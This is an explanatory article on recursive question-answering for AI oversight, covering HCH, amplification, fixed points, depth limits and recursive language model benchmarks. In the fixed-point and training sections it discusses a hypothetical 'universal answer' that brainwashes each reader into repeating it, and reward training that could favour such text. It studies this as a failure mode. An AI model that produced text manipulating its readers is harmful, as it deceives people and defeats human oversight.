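# Budgets, depth limits and termination in recursive question-answering

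## How recursive question-answering works and why it may never end

Recursive question-answering is a way to answer a question too large for one person or AI model to handle at once. AI safety researchers study it because they want to supervise AI systems on work that no single person could do or judge. Whoever receives the question can answer it or split it into subquestions. Each subquestion goes to a fresh copy of the same person or model, and that copy has the same choice. Because no copy is required to answer, each can ask more subquestions instead, and the process may never end.

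### The question tree

In the literature, H is the person or model that does one short step of work. Ought, a non-profit that studied how far people can solve problems in small separate pieces, gives an example in its review *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. H is a human worker who has 15 minutes to answer "What is 351 * 5019?" She works in a simple table with room for the question, any subquestions and their answers, and her reply. She might ask the subquestion "What is 300 * 5019?" A separate instance of H receives that question in a table of the same shape, may ask subquestions of her own, and sends back a reply, which appears in the first table.

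Most adults could do this sum on paper well within 15 minutes. To make the splitting necessary, suppose that H can add, can put zeros on the end of a number, can multiply by one, and can multiply two numbers that each have a single non-zero digit, but can do nothing harder. Ordinary long multiplication then gives these questions, each indented under the question that it helps to answer:

```
What is 351 * 5019?            1,761,669
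    What is 300 * 5019?        1,505,700
        What is 3 * 5019?         15,057
            What is 3 * 5000?     15,000
            What is 3 * 10?           30
            What is 3 * 9?            27
    What is 50 * 5019?           250,950
        What is 5 * 5019?         25,095
            What is 5 * 5000?     25,000
            What is 5 * 10?           50
            What is 5 * 9?            45
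    What is 1 * 5019?              5,019
```

Each line is a node, which is one instance of H working on one question. The eleven questions below the top one are subcalls, questions that a node puts to a fresh instance of H. Nodes and subcalls together make up the question tree. Answers travel up the tree: the node for 3 * 5019 adds 15,000, 30 and 27, the node above it puts two zeros on the end, and the top node adds 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019. Each instance of H sees only its own question and the replies to its subquestions, so the one multiplying 3 by 9 does not know that the goal is to compute 351 * 5019.

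If subcalls took real time, the whole tree would have to fit into the top worker's 15 minutes, which would defeat the purpose. Ought therefore treats subcalls as instantaneous when reasoning about the method in the abstract. For trials with real people, it prefers to stop the clock while a worker waits and to give the table to a different worker once the answers are in, so that nobody gains extra thinking time. The new worker then has only what the table holds, including any notes the previous worker left.

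### Why split a question at all

An AI model learns a task from some signal of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But a person can neither demonstrate nor grade tasks such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. For these, developers tend to use a substitute signal such as reported user satisfaction, which a model can raise by making things look better than they are.

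A question tree could supply the missing signal. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes a person who cannot defend a whole network of servers and routers but can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Further splitting produces jobs a person can do, such as deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. Each step is then short enough for somebody to check, and the whole tree may do what no single H could.

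The argument assumes, as OpenAI acknowledges, that a person given a piece of a task can identify its smaller parts, and that a person can do the very small pieces. *Machine Learning Projects on IDA*, a guide for researchers who want to test the idea, likewise limits it to tasks where people know roughly how to proceed and can reliably solve the easy instances. Long multiplication meets both conditions, but it is much less clear whether policy analysis does.

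A tree of checkable steps can still produce a wrong answer. As Ought notes, one wrong reply can spoil every answer above it, and the chance that some call fails rises with the number of calls. If each node had an independent one per cent chance of error and any error ruined the result, the twelve-node tree above would be right about 89 per cent of the time, and a tree of a thousand nodes about four times in 100,000. These figures are pessimistic, because workers can catch some errors by comparing replies. Ought also worries that a large computation might go wrong even though no worker did anything that looked like a mistake given what she could see, a problem that checking single steps would not address.

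### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Amplification means making H more capable by letting it send subquestions to copies of itself or to a model trained to imitate it. In the version that Christiano and colleagues describe, H reads a question and asks a subquestion, which a model called X answers. H asks a fixed number of subquestions this way before writing the final answer. H and the copies of X together form the amplified system. The copies don't have to work together efficiently, because their answers are still worth learning from if ten copies do even 10 per cent better than one.

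Distillation, the learning step, trains a model X to give directly the answers that an amplified H gives slowly. At first X replies at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the easy questions. X learns those answers, H can then rely on X for slightly harder questions, and the cycle continues. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* cites the Go program AlphaGo Zero as a precedent. The program chose each move by 1,600 steps of search and meanwhile trained a network to pick the move without searching. If all goes well, X comes to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H, although no round of training splits a question more than one level down. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems with a hand-written program in the role of H, and they say that the results give no evidence about whether people can split up real-world tasks.

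HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the ideal case, in which H can consult further copies without limit. Its definition is circular, like its name. *Epistemology of HCH* starts from a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had that same machine to consult. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Nobody can build this, but it serves as a target for practical schemes, which try to approximate the judgement a person would reach with unlimited help from copies of themselves.

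HCH has a weak and a strong version. Weak HCH, the original, passes only short plain messages between copies, so a list of a million numbers could never reach the first worker. Strong HCH also allows follow-up messages to a copy that has already replied, and pointers, which are short labels for data that a node can pass on without reading it. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* argues that weak HCH can solve any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, and lists strong HCH as able to solve every problem that a computer can decide.

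### How the recursion fails to end

Suppose that H reads "What is 351 * 5019?" and puts exactly the same question to a fresh copy of H. The copy is in the same position and does the same thing, as does every copy after it. The chain never ends, and every copy waits for an answer while none does any multiplication. No copy can notice the problem, because each sees only its own question and cannot tell whether it is first in the chain or thousandth. If a copy far down the chain did answer, the others would only relay the reply, and the chain would have produced nothing that the first H could not have produced alone.

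Repetition is easy to spot from outside the tree, but a chain can also continue forever without repeating. H might reason, correctly, that 351 * 5019 equals 351 * 5020 minus 351, and ask for 351 * 5020. The next worker asks for 351 * 5021, and so on. Every question is new and every step is valid arithmetic, so a supervisor who checked the steps one at a time would pass them all.

Recursion can also get stuck in a circle. If A depends on B, B on C, and C on A, each node waits for another and none can finish. Circles can arise even in a carefully written procedure. One of the toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used asks for the shortest route between two points in a network of one-way links. To find the first stop on the route from x to y, their hand-written H begins by asking that same question. It then gets a second suggestion, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour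 of x, and checks whether each suggestion is a neighbour of x. If neither is, it returns a random neighbour. If both are, it asks about distances and keeps the closer one. In a tree made only of copies of H, each copy would pass the same question to another copy without end. The experiments did not hang because the subquestions went to X, the model in training, which answered at once with whatever it had learned so far.

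The multiplication tree avoids this because each split leaves simpler numbers to multiply, and after finitely many splits they are simple enough for H to multiply unaided. A way of splitting questions is well-founded if every chain of subquestions ends after finitely many steps. H could try to guarantee this by asking only questions that are smaller than its own in some agreed sense. That is easy to arrange for numbers, but it is harder to say whether "What are the biggest risks of this plan?" is smaller than "Is this plan a good idea?"

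Even a tree that certainly ends may be too large to run. Another of the toy problems asks for the sum of a function over all strings of zeros and ones that fit a pattern such as 0 * * 1 * 0, where each star can be either digit. H asks two subquestions, one with the first star replaced by 0 and one with it replaced by 1, and adds the replies. Each subquestion has one star fewer, so every chain must end, and no step is harder than an addition. But each star doubles the number of subquestions at the bottom. Six stars give 64, while sixty give more than a quintillion, which would take a single worker over 36 billion years at one second each. Christiano and colleagues found that none of their five ways of splitting problems was efficient when run directly as a recursive program.

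### Halting, meaning and cost

These failures need different remedies because a question-answering process must meet three separate requirements. It must halt, its answer must bear some known relation to what H would conclude with proper help, and it must not take too much time or computation.

A process can meet any two of these and still be useless, and one that meets only one can still look finished. The sixty-star sum halts with the right answer but takes far too much work. The shortest-route program, with an untrained X behind it, halts after a few quick calls but returns something close to a guess. Cutting off an endless chain after a thousand workers also gives something close to a guess, since the last worker must say something and everyone above her passes it on. For questions that run in a circle, it may not even be clear what question a right answer would be answering. The usual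 approach is to look for a fixed point, a table of answers that stays the same when H uses it to work out every question again, but there may be more than one such table.

Ought would like a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough to reach that quality. This would ensure that the process halts with a meaningful answer, but the computation could still cost more than anyone could pay.

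Four methods address these demands. A depth limit caps how deeply subcalls can nest. A compute budget limits the calls, tokens or time that a node can use itself or allocate to its subcalls. Memoization stores each answer and reuses it when the same question recurs. Distillation replaces whole branches of the tree with a trained model, so that one fast call does the work that copies of H would have done slowly.

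## The unbounded tree and when its answers are well defined

Depth limits, budgets, stored answers and trained models all stand in for the unbounded tree, HCH. To judge how closely a stand-in matches HCH, a researcher first has to know what HCH would answer. Depending on how H asks subquestions, HCH can have exactly one possible answer, many possible answers, or only a random answer.

### HCH as an equation

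Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published his definition of HCH in January 2016 and later reposted it on the forum LessWrong as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). He calls HCH the best way he knows to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he says it has plenty of problems.

One of the problems is easier to see when the definition is an equation. Let M be a table that lists, for every question q, the probability of each possible answer. Now let H work on q with M to consult. Each time H asks a subquestion, she receives a reply picked at random with the probabilities in the table, and if she asks again she gets a fresh pick. Write H[M](q) for the probabilities of the answers that H then gives. M is a fixed point if:

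```
M(q) = H[M](q)    for every question q
```

The equation requires only that a table's answers be consistent. It specifies no tree, starting point or order of work, so a table can satisfy it even if nobody worked out the answers.

### Three ways to handle one question

Suppose there is only one question, "Is this plan safe?", with two possible answers, "yes" and "no". Let m be the probability that the table gives "yes".

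**H relays the question.** She asks a copy "Is this plan safe?" and repeats the reply. She therefore answers "yes" with the same probability m as the copy, so the equation becomes m = m, which every value of m satisfies. A table that always answers "yes" is a fixed point, and so is one that always answers "no" or answers "yes" 37 per cent of the time.

**H asks a copy and gives the opposite answer.** The equation becomes m = 1 − m, so m must be one half. No table with a definite answer works, because if the copy always replied "yes", H would always answer "no", and vice versa.

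**H sometimes answers for herself.** One time in ten she answers "yes" without asking anyone, and otherwise she relays. The equation becomes m = 0.1 + 0.9m, and the only solution is m = 1. If she has any chance above zero of answering for herself, even one in a million, there is still a single fixed point, and it contains only the answer she gives without asking.

At least one fixed point exists under mild conditions. If messages have a maximum length, there are finitely many questions and answers. If each H may also ask only a limited number of subquestions, a small change in the table makes only a small change in H's answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to continuous maps, then guarantees a table that H leaves unchanged. The theorem does not establish how many such tables there are or whether any of them is good.

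### The universal answer

The LessWrong user cousin_it suggested in a comment on the 2018 post that HCH probably has many fixed points, some of which might be weird. In one, HCH returns a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes the person reading it into returning the same text. In another, HCH is irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. He also asked whether a practical approximation, which would not simulate large numbers of people, would reach the right fixed point.

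In reply, paulfchristiano conceded the main point, that if the queries are not well-founded, specifying H does not determine HCH and a whole class of solutions exists. He said that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

Suppose every entry in the table is the same universal answer u. This table is a fixed point if, for every question, H consults the table before answering and repeats u after reading it. No H has to invent u, because each one repeats it from her copy.

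Both conditions are hard to meet. It is far from obvious that any text could have this effect on a careful person, whatever her task. And a single H who reads "What is 3 * 9?" and writes 27 without asking anyone rules out the table. The text u could still fill the entries for harder questions, though, if H never answers those alone.

This can't happen if the questions are well-founded. Every chain of subquestions then ends at a question that H answers without help, so her answer there doesn't depend on the table. Answers one step up depend only on those answers, answers two steps up depend only on the first two layers, and so on, so exactly one table fits. The text u could appear in that table only if some H wrote u unprompted, which would be a fault in H rather than a matter of choosing between fixed points.

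Two other commenters under the post proposed ways to keep questions well-founded. Richard_Kennaway suggested a rule of asking only smaller questions. He doubted that this would gain much, since the machine would then give the same answer as an unaided Hugh, only faster. That is true if Hugh has unlimited time and a large notebook, because he could work through the whole tree himself, but not if he has only an hour.

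Vaniver suggested that Hugh could send extra information down with each question, such as the number of times earlier copies have divided the problem, or the full list of questions above. A copy who sees that list can notice if the questions are going in a circle. A copy who gets stuck can reply that she did not know how to make progress. Including the count also makes "Is this plan safe?" at step 7 a separate entry in the table from the same words at step 8. If no copy may ask anything after step 20, every chain of questions ends.

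### When halting settles the answer

Uniqueness requires less than well-foundedness. The H who answers for herself one time in ten might relay a thousand times in a row, and an endless chain is conceivable but has probability zero. This is enough for uniqueness, because all fixed points agree on q if the process that starts from q halts with probability one. The proof takes three steps.

1. Take any fixed point M. Because M(q) = H[M](q), replacing the table's answer to q with an H who consults the table does not change the probabilities. Replace the replies that this H receives in the same way, and continue until there are n levels of H, counting the top node as level 1. The table now supplies replies only to the nodes at level n, and the answer at the top still has the probabilities M(q).
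2. Take a second fixed point, M′, and build the same tree. Run the two trees side by side, and let matching nodes make the same random choices. The runs are identical until some node at level n consults a table. If no node does, both trees give the same answer.
3. Let d(n) be the probability that the process goes deeper than n levels. The two trees can disagree only in those runs, so no answer to q can have probabilities in M and M′ that differ by more than d(n). This holds for every n. If the process halts with probability one, d(n) shrinks to zero as n grows, which leaves no room for any difference.

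The proof assumes that each H asks finitely many subquestions and finishes her own short step once she has the replies. It covers only q and the questions that a run from q can reach. The same H may relay some unrelated question forever without affecting the answer to q.

Step 3 also bounds the error from cutting the tree off. We can replace M′ with a placeholder table, which contains whatever the nodes at the limit receive instead of real replies. The comparison still works, so the answer probabilities of a tree with n levels differ from those of the unbounded tree by at most d(n). For the H who answers "yes" one time in ten, d(n) is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1 per cent at 44 levels.

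The table below gives the probability of "yes" at the top of the tree when the placeholder is always "no".

| Levels of H | H relays | H reverses | H answers "yes" one time in ten, otherwise relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 34.4% |
| 44 | 0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| 45 | 0% | 100% | 99.1% |

The tree of the H who reverses gives "no" at every even number of levels and "yes" at every odd number, so its answer never settles. A researcher who tried 10, 20 and 30 levels would see "no" each time and might conclude that the answer had converged. The H who relays gives the same answer at every depth, but that answer is only the placeholder. Stability as the tree grows is therefore weak evidence that an answer is the answer of HCH. It is better to count how often runs reach the limit, which estimates d(n)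 directly.

A recursive process can halt with probability one and still run for a long time. Suppose H answers at once half the time and otherwise puts the question to two fresh copies, so that each node makes one subcall on average. This process halts with probability one, but about 2 per cent of runs go deeper than 100 levels, and the average number of nodes is infinite. The same can happen in recursive programs that make random choices. *Reasoning about Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (Olmedo, Kaminski and colleagues, 2016) proves that a program with a finite average running time halts with probability one, provided that it contains no command to abort. The paper's counterexample to the converse is a random walk along a line, which finishes with probability one but takes infinitely long on average.

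### If the process may never halt

One of the programs that Olmedo and colleagues analyse stops immediately with probability one half and otherwise calls itself three times in a row. Let x be the probability that it halts. Either it stops at once or all three calls have to halt, so:

```
x = 1/2 + x³/2
```

The two solutions of this equation between 0 and 1 are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The correct value is 0.618, although the equation alone is not enough to show this.

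Olmedo and colleagues identify the correct value by cutting the program off at successive depths. The zeroth version aborts immediately. Each later version runs the program once, with every recursive call replaced by a call to the previous version. The chances of halting for the first five versions are 0, 0.5, 0.5625, 0.589 and 0.602, and later versions approach 0.618 without exceeding it. Olmedo and colleagues prove that for any program of this kind the limit of the cut-off versions is the least fixed point, meaning the solution that gives each outcome no more probability than any other solution does.

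The same equation gives a small model of the universal answer. Suppose that H gives a sound answer on her own half the time and otherwise asks three copies. If all three replies are sound, so is her answer. If any reply is u, she repeats u. The probability of a sound answer satisfies the equation, so HCH has two fixed points. In one, every answer is sound. In the other, about 38 per cent of answers are u, even though no H would write u on her own.

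The difference between the two, 38 per cent, is also the probability that the process never halts. It can't be larger, because the three-step proof above shows that fixed points can disagree about q by at most the probability that a run from q never ends. If H asked two copies instead of three, the process would halt with probability one and the fixed point containing u would no longer exist.

In the least fixed point for HCH, the probabilities in an entry may add up to less than 100 per cent, and the shortfall is the probability that the process never ends and so gives no answer. The table starts empty and is filled in by adding levels of H. Each new level can turn a missing answer into a real one but never changes an existing answer, so the table converges. For the H who relays and the H who reverses, it stays empty. For the H who asks three copies, it gives a sound answer with probability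 0.618 and no answer otherwise, and u never appears.

This is a cautious reading of HCH, and it has practical drawbacks. No general method can distinguish a run that will never halt from one that is merely long, so a user may wait forever for a blank answer. A single subcall that never returns also blocks the node above it, even if H could have answered without the reply.

A natural fix is to tell H when a subcall has failed and let her carry on, but this can remove the guarantee that the table settles. Suppose the H who reverses her copy's answer says "yes" whenever she hears that the copy gave none. With zero levels there is no answer. One level gives "yes", two give "no" and three give "yes", so the answers alternate again. H is in the same position if she acts on the message that Vaniver proposed, in which a copy reports that she could make no progress.

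### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, also developed a way to fill the blanks for game theory, where players try to predict one another. If two programs each predict the other by running its source code, both loop forever. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs could consult instead. A program submits a description of a machine and a probability p, and the oracle indicates whether the machine returns 1 with a probability above p. The machine may itself consult the oracle.

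For a machine that is sure to halt and return 0 or 1, the rules are:

- if the machine returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle gives 1;
- if the machine returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle gives 0;
- if the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either, at random.

The last rule deals with machines that contradict predictions about themselves. One such machine queries the oracle on whether it will return 1 with probability above one half, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle gave 1 more than half the time, the machine would return 1 less than half the time, and the rules would require the oracle to give 0. The same reasoning excludes an oracle that gives 0 more than half the time. The oracle must therefore give each answer exactly half the time, as it was for the H who reverses.

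Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle obeys these rules for every such machine at once. Their proof treats the oracle's answers and the machines' output probabilities as one large table and applies an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which, unlike Brouwer's, allows several outcomes at one point. They also prove a stronger version for machines that may never halt. In effect, the oracle assigns each machine a probability of returning 1 between the chance that it does return 1 and the chance that it does not return 0. An endless run can therefore count as a 1, a 0 or a mixture, as long as all the assignments are consistent, whereas the least fixed point would leave that run blank.

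HCH has to handle more than yes-or-no questions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends reflective oracles to larger sets of outputs. It also describes limit-computable strategies for players, meaning that a program can reach them by revising its guesses, though there may never be a way to tell that a guess is final.

These theorems guarantee that a consistent oracle exists, but there may be many. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether the machine itself will return 1 with probability above one half, then returns the oracle's answer. It can consistently return 1 always, never or exactly half the time, and the rules do not favour any of the three.

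The same difficulty arises in games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it. Suppose two players receive $10 each if both choose heads, $1 each if both choose tails, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing heads is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing tails, because in either case a player who switched alone would get nothing. So one reflective oracle leads the players to $10 each and another to $1 each, and both obey all the rules. A reflective oracle for HCH could likewise obey all the rules and still contain the universal answer.

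### How training can reach a bad fixed point

When a model X learns to copy an H who consults X, the training error is zero once X's answers match H's, which is the fixed-point equation with X in place of M. A table of universal answers would match as perfectly as a table of sound ones, so a developer cannot tell from a low training error which of them X has learned. If H only relays, X would keep whatever answers it gave at the start, because H would return them as the correct ones.

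Starting from people who work alone avoids some of this. Rafael Harth, another commenter under the 2018 post, describes building the system in stages. A model first learns to predict the unaided human, and each later model learns from the previous stage. If every stage were exact, this would be a cut-off tree with the unaided human's answers as the placeholder, and the bound d(n) would apply. Harth notes that reaching the full limit would take infinitely many training steps.

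Real training is not exact, and small errors can compound. HCHᴾ, the version of HCH that uses a prediction algorithm P, allows for this. paulfchristiano defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ, and stresses that this differs from P's prediction of HCH. In HCHᴾ, the human works from replies that already contain P's mistakes.

How much this matters depends on how often H corrects the replies. Suppose that H gives a sound answer without relying on the replies one time in a hundred and otherwise relays them, and that each round of training makes a further 0.1 per cent of answers wrong. Every answer in the only exact fixed point is sound, but H removes just one per cent of the wrong answers in each round, so they build up until about 10 per cent of X's answers are wrong.

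The H who asks three copies does worse. If X never produces u at the start, u never appears. But if 1 per cent of X's replies are u at the start, the share rises to about 1.5 per cent after one round and 26 per cent after ten, before levelling off near 38 per cent. While u is rare, each round multiplies its share by about one and a half, because H asks an average of one and a half subquestions and a single bad reply is enough to persuade her. The sound fixed point exists, but training moves away from it after any small error. These numbers come from an invented H, and how a real person or model would respond to such a text is an open question.

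Training by reward could make matters worse. In max-HCH, another variant in the 2018 post, a learning algorithm looks for the output that a human will rate most highly after consulting max-HCH. If max-HCH recommends u, the human will rate u highly. The reward would then favor u, whereas a system that only imitates H would have to come across u by accident.

There is some informal evidence that copies of a model can draw each other into odd patterns. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes letting two copies of the same model talk freely for up to 30 turns. Some pairs ended up repeating themselves word for word. One commenter measured the repetition by compressing the transcripts. Those from Trinity Large shrank by a factor of 57, compared with about 11 for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The parallel with HCH is loose because the copies, unlike the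 nodes of a question tree, had no question to answer and could see the whole conversation. Repetition is also a much weaker effect than a text that persuades every reader to pass it on.

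## Depth limits

The simplest way to make a question tree end is to cap how deeply subcalls can nest. The top node starts with a counter, such as 3, and each subcall gets its parent's counter minus one. When the counter reaches zero, H must answer without making subcalls.

```
answer(question, depth):
    if depth is 0:
        return H's answer without help
    subquestions = whatever H chooses to ask
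    replies = answer(s, depth - 1) for each subquestion s
    return H's answer, given the replies
```

The multiplication tree for 351 * 5019 fits a limit of 3. Its top node has a counter of 3, the node for 300 * 5019 has 2, the node for 3 * 5019 has 1, and the node for 3 * 5000 has 0. With a limit of 2, H would receive 3 * 5019 with no subcalls left. She would have to do that multiplication directly, though she normally splits it up, and a mistake there would make the total wrong.

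Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, a programming guide from Ought, build a small Python program that works this way, with a language model as H. The code is in Ought's *Recursive amplification*, one chapter of the guide, and a single line enforces the limit:

```
subs = await get_subs(question, depth - 1) if depth > 0 else []
```

Above depth 0, the program collects subquestions and their answers and puts them in the model's prompt as background information. At depth 0 there are no subquestions, so the model gets only the original question. The program requests subquestions at every depth above 0, even for a question the model could answer at once. One of the chapter's exercises is to let the model choose to answer early, remove the depth limit, and see how deep the recursion goes on different questions.

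### What a depth limit costs

Suppose that every node with a counter above zero makes b subcalls. A tree with limit n then has one node at the top, b below it, b² below those, and so on down to bⁿ. Call the total S. Multiplying S by b and subtracting S cancels almost every term:

```
S      = 1 + b + b² + ... + bⁿ
bS     =     b + b² + ... + bⁿ + bⁿ⁺¹
bS - S = bⁿ⁺¹ - 1
S      = (bⁿ⁺¹ - 1) / (b - 1)
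```

If b is 1, the last step would divide by zero, but the tree is then a chain of n + 1 nodes. The table gives the number of nodes for larger branching factors.

| Depth limit | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | 111 |
| 5 | 63 | 364 | 111,111 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 88,573 | 11,111,111,111 |

Each extra level multiplies the number of model calls by about b, and most nodes are on the lowest level. With b = 3 and n = 10, the lowest level has 59,049 of the 88,573 nodes. Ought's program would call the model 118,097 times, because each node above the lowest level needs one call to write subquestions and another to answer.

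If H can stop early, the formula gives the maximum number of nodes in a tree. The multiplication tree has 12 nodes, while three subcalls per node and a depth limit of 3 would allow 40.

The formula also assumes a cap on b, which a depth limit does not set. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a specially built model with two levels can solve any problem that a computer can solve with a given amount of memory, although neither level holds much more text than would fit in that memory. The lower level does part of a computation and returns an unfinished request for another call. The upper level completes the request, which starts a fresh lower-level call where the last one stopped. Some of these problems may take exponentially many steps, so two levels can involve an enormous number of calls. If the computation never ends, neither do the calls. A depth limit therefore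 guarantees halting only if each node makes finitely many subcalls and finishes its own work.

### Halting with the wrong answer

A tree that halts can still give an answer that nobody worked out. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, writing under the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's post *AI safety via market making*, gave an example with three people in a chain:

```
H1, allowance 3:  What is 100 + 100?
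H2, allowance 2:  What is 2 * 100?
H3, allowance 1:  What is 100 + 100?  →  150
```

An allowance of 1 covers only H3's own answer, so it corresponds to a counter of zero. H3 can't ask anyone and guesses 150. H2 and H1 pass the guess up. Both made a correct step, because 100 + 100 equals 2 * 100, but neither step brought the question closer to an answer.

A larger allowance only moves the guess further down the chain. The commenter notes that the final answer stays the same however large the allowance is, provided that H keeps splitting the question in the same way. This assumes that the last H would guess 150 for either wording. If she guessed 150 for one and 180 for the other, the answer would alternate between them each time the allowance grew by one. The truncation bound d(n) doesn't help here, because this chain is certain to reach every limit.

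Someone had asked whether circular reasoning could break the link between amplification and HCH. The commenter replied that ordinary HCH has the same weakness if people lower in the tree don't see the context from higher up, but that the problem disappears if H can always split a question into smaller parts. The questioner accepted this explanation.

In the same discussion, Hubinger argued that H should be able to do so, at least in theory, for any claim that a computer could check. For example, a computer's state after step 1,000 depends on its state after step 999, and so on back to the start. His critic answered that H would not manage it in practice, and compared the claim to saying that a person could in theory write a perfect reward for an AI system. Both may be right. The step-by-step method always ends, but the chain can be as long as the computation, and few questions about policy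 or strategy come with a list of steps.

### Catching circles before the limit

If H could only ask questions smaller than the one it was given, the "100 + 100" chain couldn't occur, because 100 + 100 and 2 * 100 can't each be smaller than the other. If size is a non-negative integer, a question's size is also a sufficient depth limit. For example, a question of size 10 can lead to at most ten nested subcalls, so a limit of 10 would never cut it short. Outside arithmetic, though, H may have no way to measure a question's size.

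H could instead receive the list of questions above her, as Vaniver suggested in a comment on Christiano's post on HCH. Ought sets this as another exercise, since its basic program gives the model a subquestion without the question it is meant to help answer. In the "100 + 100" chain, H3 would see that H1 had already asked the same thing and that asking for 2 * 100 would lead back to it. She might then try something else, such as counting up from 100, though seeing the loop would not tell her how to escape it. The list also gives each H more to read. At depth 10, she has to read ten earlier questions before starting her own, and she no longer has a small, separate task.

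If H has no better idea, she can report that she made no progress, as Vaniver also proposed. H2 could then try another way of splitting the question, or pass the report up. H1 would at least know that the tree had failed, whereas 150 looks like any other answer. Ought's prompt doesn't give the model this option, and the model must answer even at depth 0. However, each retry can start another branch with its own subcalls.

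Another proposal, from the discussion under Hubinger's post, would make reaching the limit count against a claim. It applies to debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. A debater must give up some of its score each time it examines a disputed claim one level down, and it loses if it reaches the depth limit without settling the dispute. The judge ignores any claim that rests only on circular arguments and treats an endless chain of support as no support. Asked about a stalemate in which neither debater gives up score, the proposer said that a debater with a good argument would choose to do so in order to present it. The proposal stops a debater from winning by prolonging the dispute until the limit, but it also penalizes a true answer whose support needs more levels than the limit allows.

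### Ten levels of ten

A commenter on Christiano's definition of HCH asked him for the hardest problem he could imagine it solving if it were limited to ten levels, and each person had a day to think and could send ten queries to the next level. Christiano replied that it depended on the person, but guessed that such a tree could do something roughly as hard as going "from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the workers could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

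A counter that starts at 9 gives ten levels, so the tree has (10¹⁰ − 1)/9 nodes, or 1,111,111,111. If each node takes one person a day, the whole tree takes about 1.1 billion person-days, or about three million years for one person working every day. The lowest level, where nobody can ask for help, accounts for a billion of those days.

The wait would drop from three million years to at most ten days if every H sent all ten queries at once and enough people were available, but then no query could build on the reply to an earlier one. If every H instead waited for each reply before writing her next query, only one person would be working at any moment, and the wait would be the full three million years.

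The commenter doubted Christiano's guess, because one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels. Three million years of labour is plenty for learning physics, so the disagreement is about whether day-long pieces of work can add up to a theory. Nobody in the tree has time to learn general relativity. The person at the top has one day to ask questions, read ten replies and write an answer. Pointers would let her pass a long derivation to someone else without reading it, but she would still have to rely on others' reports that it was sound. No trial has come near this scale, and the guess remains an intuition.

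### Measurements with language models

Experiments with language models have tested much shallower trees. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that lets a model work on text too long for it to read at once. The system stores the text as a variable in a programming session. The top-level model, called the root, sees only basic facts about the text, such as its length and opening words. It writes code to inspect parts of the text, and that code can call a model on as many parts as the root chooses. The variable acts much like a pointer in strong HCH, since the root can pass on text it has not read.

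In this system, the root can write code at depth 0 but cannot make subcalls. At depth 1, it can also call an ordinary language model. At depth 2 or more, the models it calls get their own programming sessions and can make further subcalls. The first version of the paper went no deeper than 1, while a later revision compares depths 0 to 3.

Zhang and colleagues used four tests. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large collections of program code. BrowseComp-Plus has 150 questions, each requiring facts from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG has 50 tasks in which the model must label nearly every entry in a long list and combine the labels. OOLONG-Pairs has 20 tasks that involve nearly every pair of entries. In one set of runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 was the root model and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the subcalls. Another set used Qwen3-Coder-480B, an openly available model. The table shows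 scores out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Model and depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
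| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 36.0 ($0.06) | 0.1 ($0.05) |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 ($0.18) | 46.0 ($0.82) | 43.5 ($0.32) | 17.3 ($1.77) |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 ($0.92) | 44.7 ($0.84) | 48.0 ($0.61) | 23.1 ($1.02) |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 ($1.88) | 68.0 ($1.05) | 26.0 ($1.03) | 19.0 ($1.61) |
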